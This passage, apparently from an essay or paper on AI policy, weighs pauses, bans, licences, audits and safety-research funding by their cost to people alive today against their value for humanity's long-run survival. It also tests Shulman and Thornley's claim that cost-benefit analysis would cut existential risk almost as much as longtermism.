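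Unless it gives other figures, the table assumes a 20% risk from an immediate launch and 1,400 more years of life after a successful one. It uses the same illustrative amounts as above for reporting laws, surveillance and refuges.

| Policy | Cost to people alive today | Cut in risk needed | Without future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded safety research | $10 billion | 0.002 points | Stands |
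| Disclosure, incident reports and audits | $1 billion over ten years, with no delay | 0.0002 points | Stands |
| Licences | Testing and any delay | 0.5 points for each year of delay | Depends on the danger and on how strict the licence is |
| Pause of three and a half months before release | A short delay | 0.2 points | Stands if research is fast at that stage |
| Ten-year ban | Ten years of deaths that medicine might have prevented, plus enforcement | About 6 points, plus any risk from enforcement | Depends on the danger, and fails at 5% |
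| Permanent ban | All the benefits of superintelligence | Removes the whole risk, which must exceed 97%, or 33% if success adds only 20 years | Depends on the danger and the medicine |
| Worldwide surveillance | Lost privacy and a risk of tyranny | 3.5 points | Depends on the danger, and is hard to defend at 5% |
| Waiting for the risk to fall from 2% to 1% | Nearly seven years, during which 5% of people die | About 4 points, but it achieves only 1 | Falls |
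| Refuges | $1.65 billion a year | Saves lives at seven times the accepted cost | Falls, unless citizens choose to pay |

Whether to wait seven years to cut AI risk from 2% to 1% clearly depends on whether future people count. Other existential dangers add about 0.7 percentage points of risk over those years if their yearly risk is 0.1%, so the wait is worth it for humanity's long-run survival. But people alive today would give up about four times as much safety as they gained.

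Precautions that require very large sacrifices are not justified without considering future people, for a similar reason. Shulman and Thornley point out that extremely cautious regulation might deprive people of cures for diseases and new consumer goods. People alive today can reasonably accept a loss of this size to prevent a large risk, but they have little reason to accept it to remove a very small one.

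### Danger matters more than philosophy in many cases

The next table compares how someone's view of future generations and the initial AI risk each affect the length of pause they would support. It assumes that research lowers the risk by 10% a year, that 0.75% of people die each year, and that other existential risks total 0.1% a year. Because the table ignores ageing, the longer waits for people alive today are a few years too long.

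| Risk of launching today | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | 16 years |
| 20% | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 38 years |
| 95% | 26 years | 44 years |

Someone who counts only people alive today and puts the risk at 50% should want a longer delay than a longtermist who puts it at 5%. If the proposal were an 18-year moratorium, the first would vote for it and the second against it, the opposite of what their philosophies suggest. Raising the estimated risk from 5% to 50% adds 20 years to the best wait for people alive today, while counting future people adds 16 to 18 years in every row. Both risk estimates are common among people who have studied the subject, so arguments about the danger could change as many votes as arguments about population ethics.

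The estimated danger can matter even more in deciding whether to impose a ban. Assuming 1,400 extra years of life, someone who puts the danger at 5% loses from every year of a ban without research progress, while someone who puts it at 95% gains. If future people count, both still want to know whether research is making progress, because a delay without progress only exposes humanity to other dangers.

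The two views agree on research and audits but disagree about how long to delay launch. They disagree most when the danger is moderate or low and research is slow. A longtermist who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction would wait 16 years to lower that chance by a few percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive today would want companies to launch at once, or after a few months if a late pause is especially productive.

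### Would cost-benefit analysis be almost as safe?

Shulman and Thornley claim that a government following cost-benefit analysis could reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that adopted strong longtermism. If they are right, longtermists lose little by accepting policies they can justify to everyone else.

They give two reasons. The first is that many of the best ways to prevent extinction are also good ways to save lives soon, so a government would fund them in either case. The second is that each further dollar achieves much less, partly because governments fund the best projects first and partly because projects can make each other less useful.

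Their example is an engineered disease with a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and a network that detects new diseases would halve the second. Either alone would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the network once the laboratories are safer would lower it by only another 0.25 points.

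We can test the claim about spending by assuming, as before, that each doubling of all past effort removes 5% of the remaining AI risk. If Americans face a 1% risk, a life is worth $10 million and the field has already spent $4 billion, cost-benefit analysis supports about $1.6 trillion of total spending, which would remove 36% of the risk. Spending 10% of US GDP for ten years, or $31 trillion, would remove 48%. The smaller budget would therefore achieve three-quarters of the reduction for about a twentieth of the money. Whether this counts as "almost as much" is debatable, but it supports Shulman and Thornley's general point.

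Delay is different, because a year of waiting does no less harm when the risk is small. For people alive today, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 6%, but someone concerned with humanity's long-run survival would keep waiting until it fell below 1%.

If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching AI at the best time for people alive today leaves a total existential risk of about 7%, including other dangers during the wait. Launching at the best time for humanity's long-run survival leaves about 4%. Compared with an immediate launch, the first policy reduces risk by 13 percentage points, about 80% of the 16-point reduction the second achieves. If the risk starts at 50%, the first policy achieves 93% of the second's reduction.

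These shares are higher than one might expect when the waits differ by 18 years, but the claim fails in other cases. At a starting risk of 5%, people alive today don't wait at all, so they achieve none of the 2.5-point reduction that a longtermist delay would bring. They also don't wait at a starting risk of 20% if research lowers the risk by only 1% a year. If people discount the future by 3% a year and expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, they wait only 2.4 years in the 20% case and achieve about a quarter of the longtermist reduction.

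A large danger can also remain when the share is high. With 100 trillion lives at stake, three percentage points are worth three trillion lives, which a strong longtermist would not regard as almost nothing, even beside the 13 points that people alive today have already removed. Shulman and Thornley's argument that longtermists should accept cost-benefit analysis in politics therefore has to rely more on what citizens will tolerate when the policy is a long delay than when it is a spending programme.

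Longtermists and people who count only those alive today can both already support public funding for safety research, which could make them disagree much less about how long to pause AI. If research lowered a 20% risk by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best pause for people alive today would last about four years and achieve 97% of the risk reduction from the longtermist pause, which would last only about three years longer.
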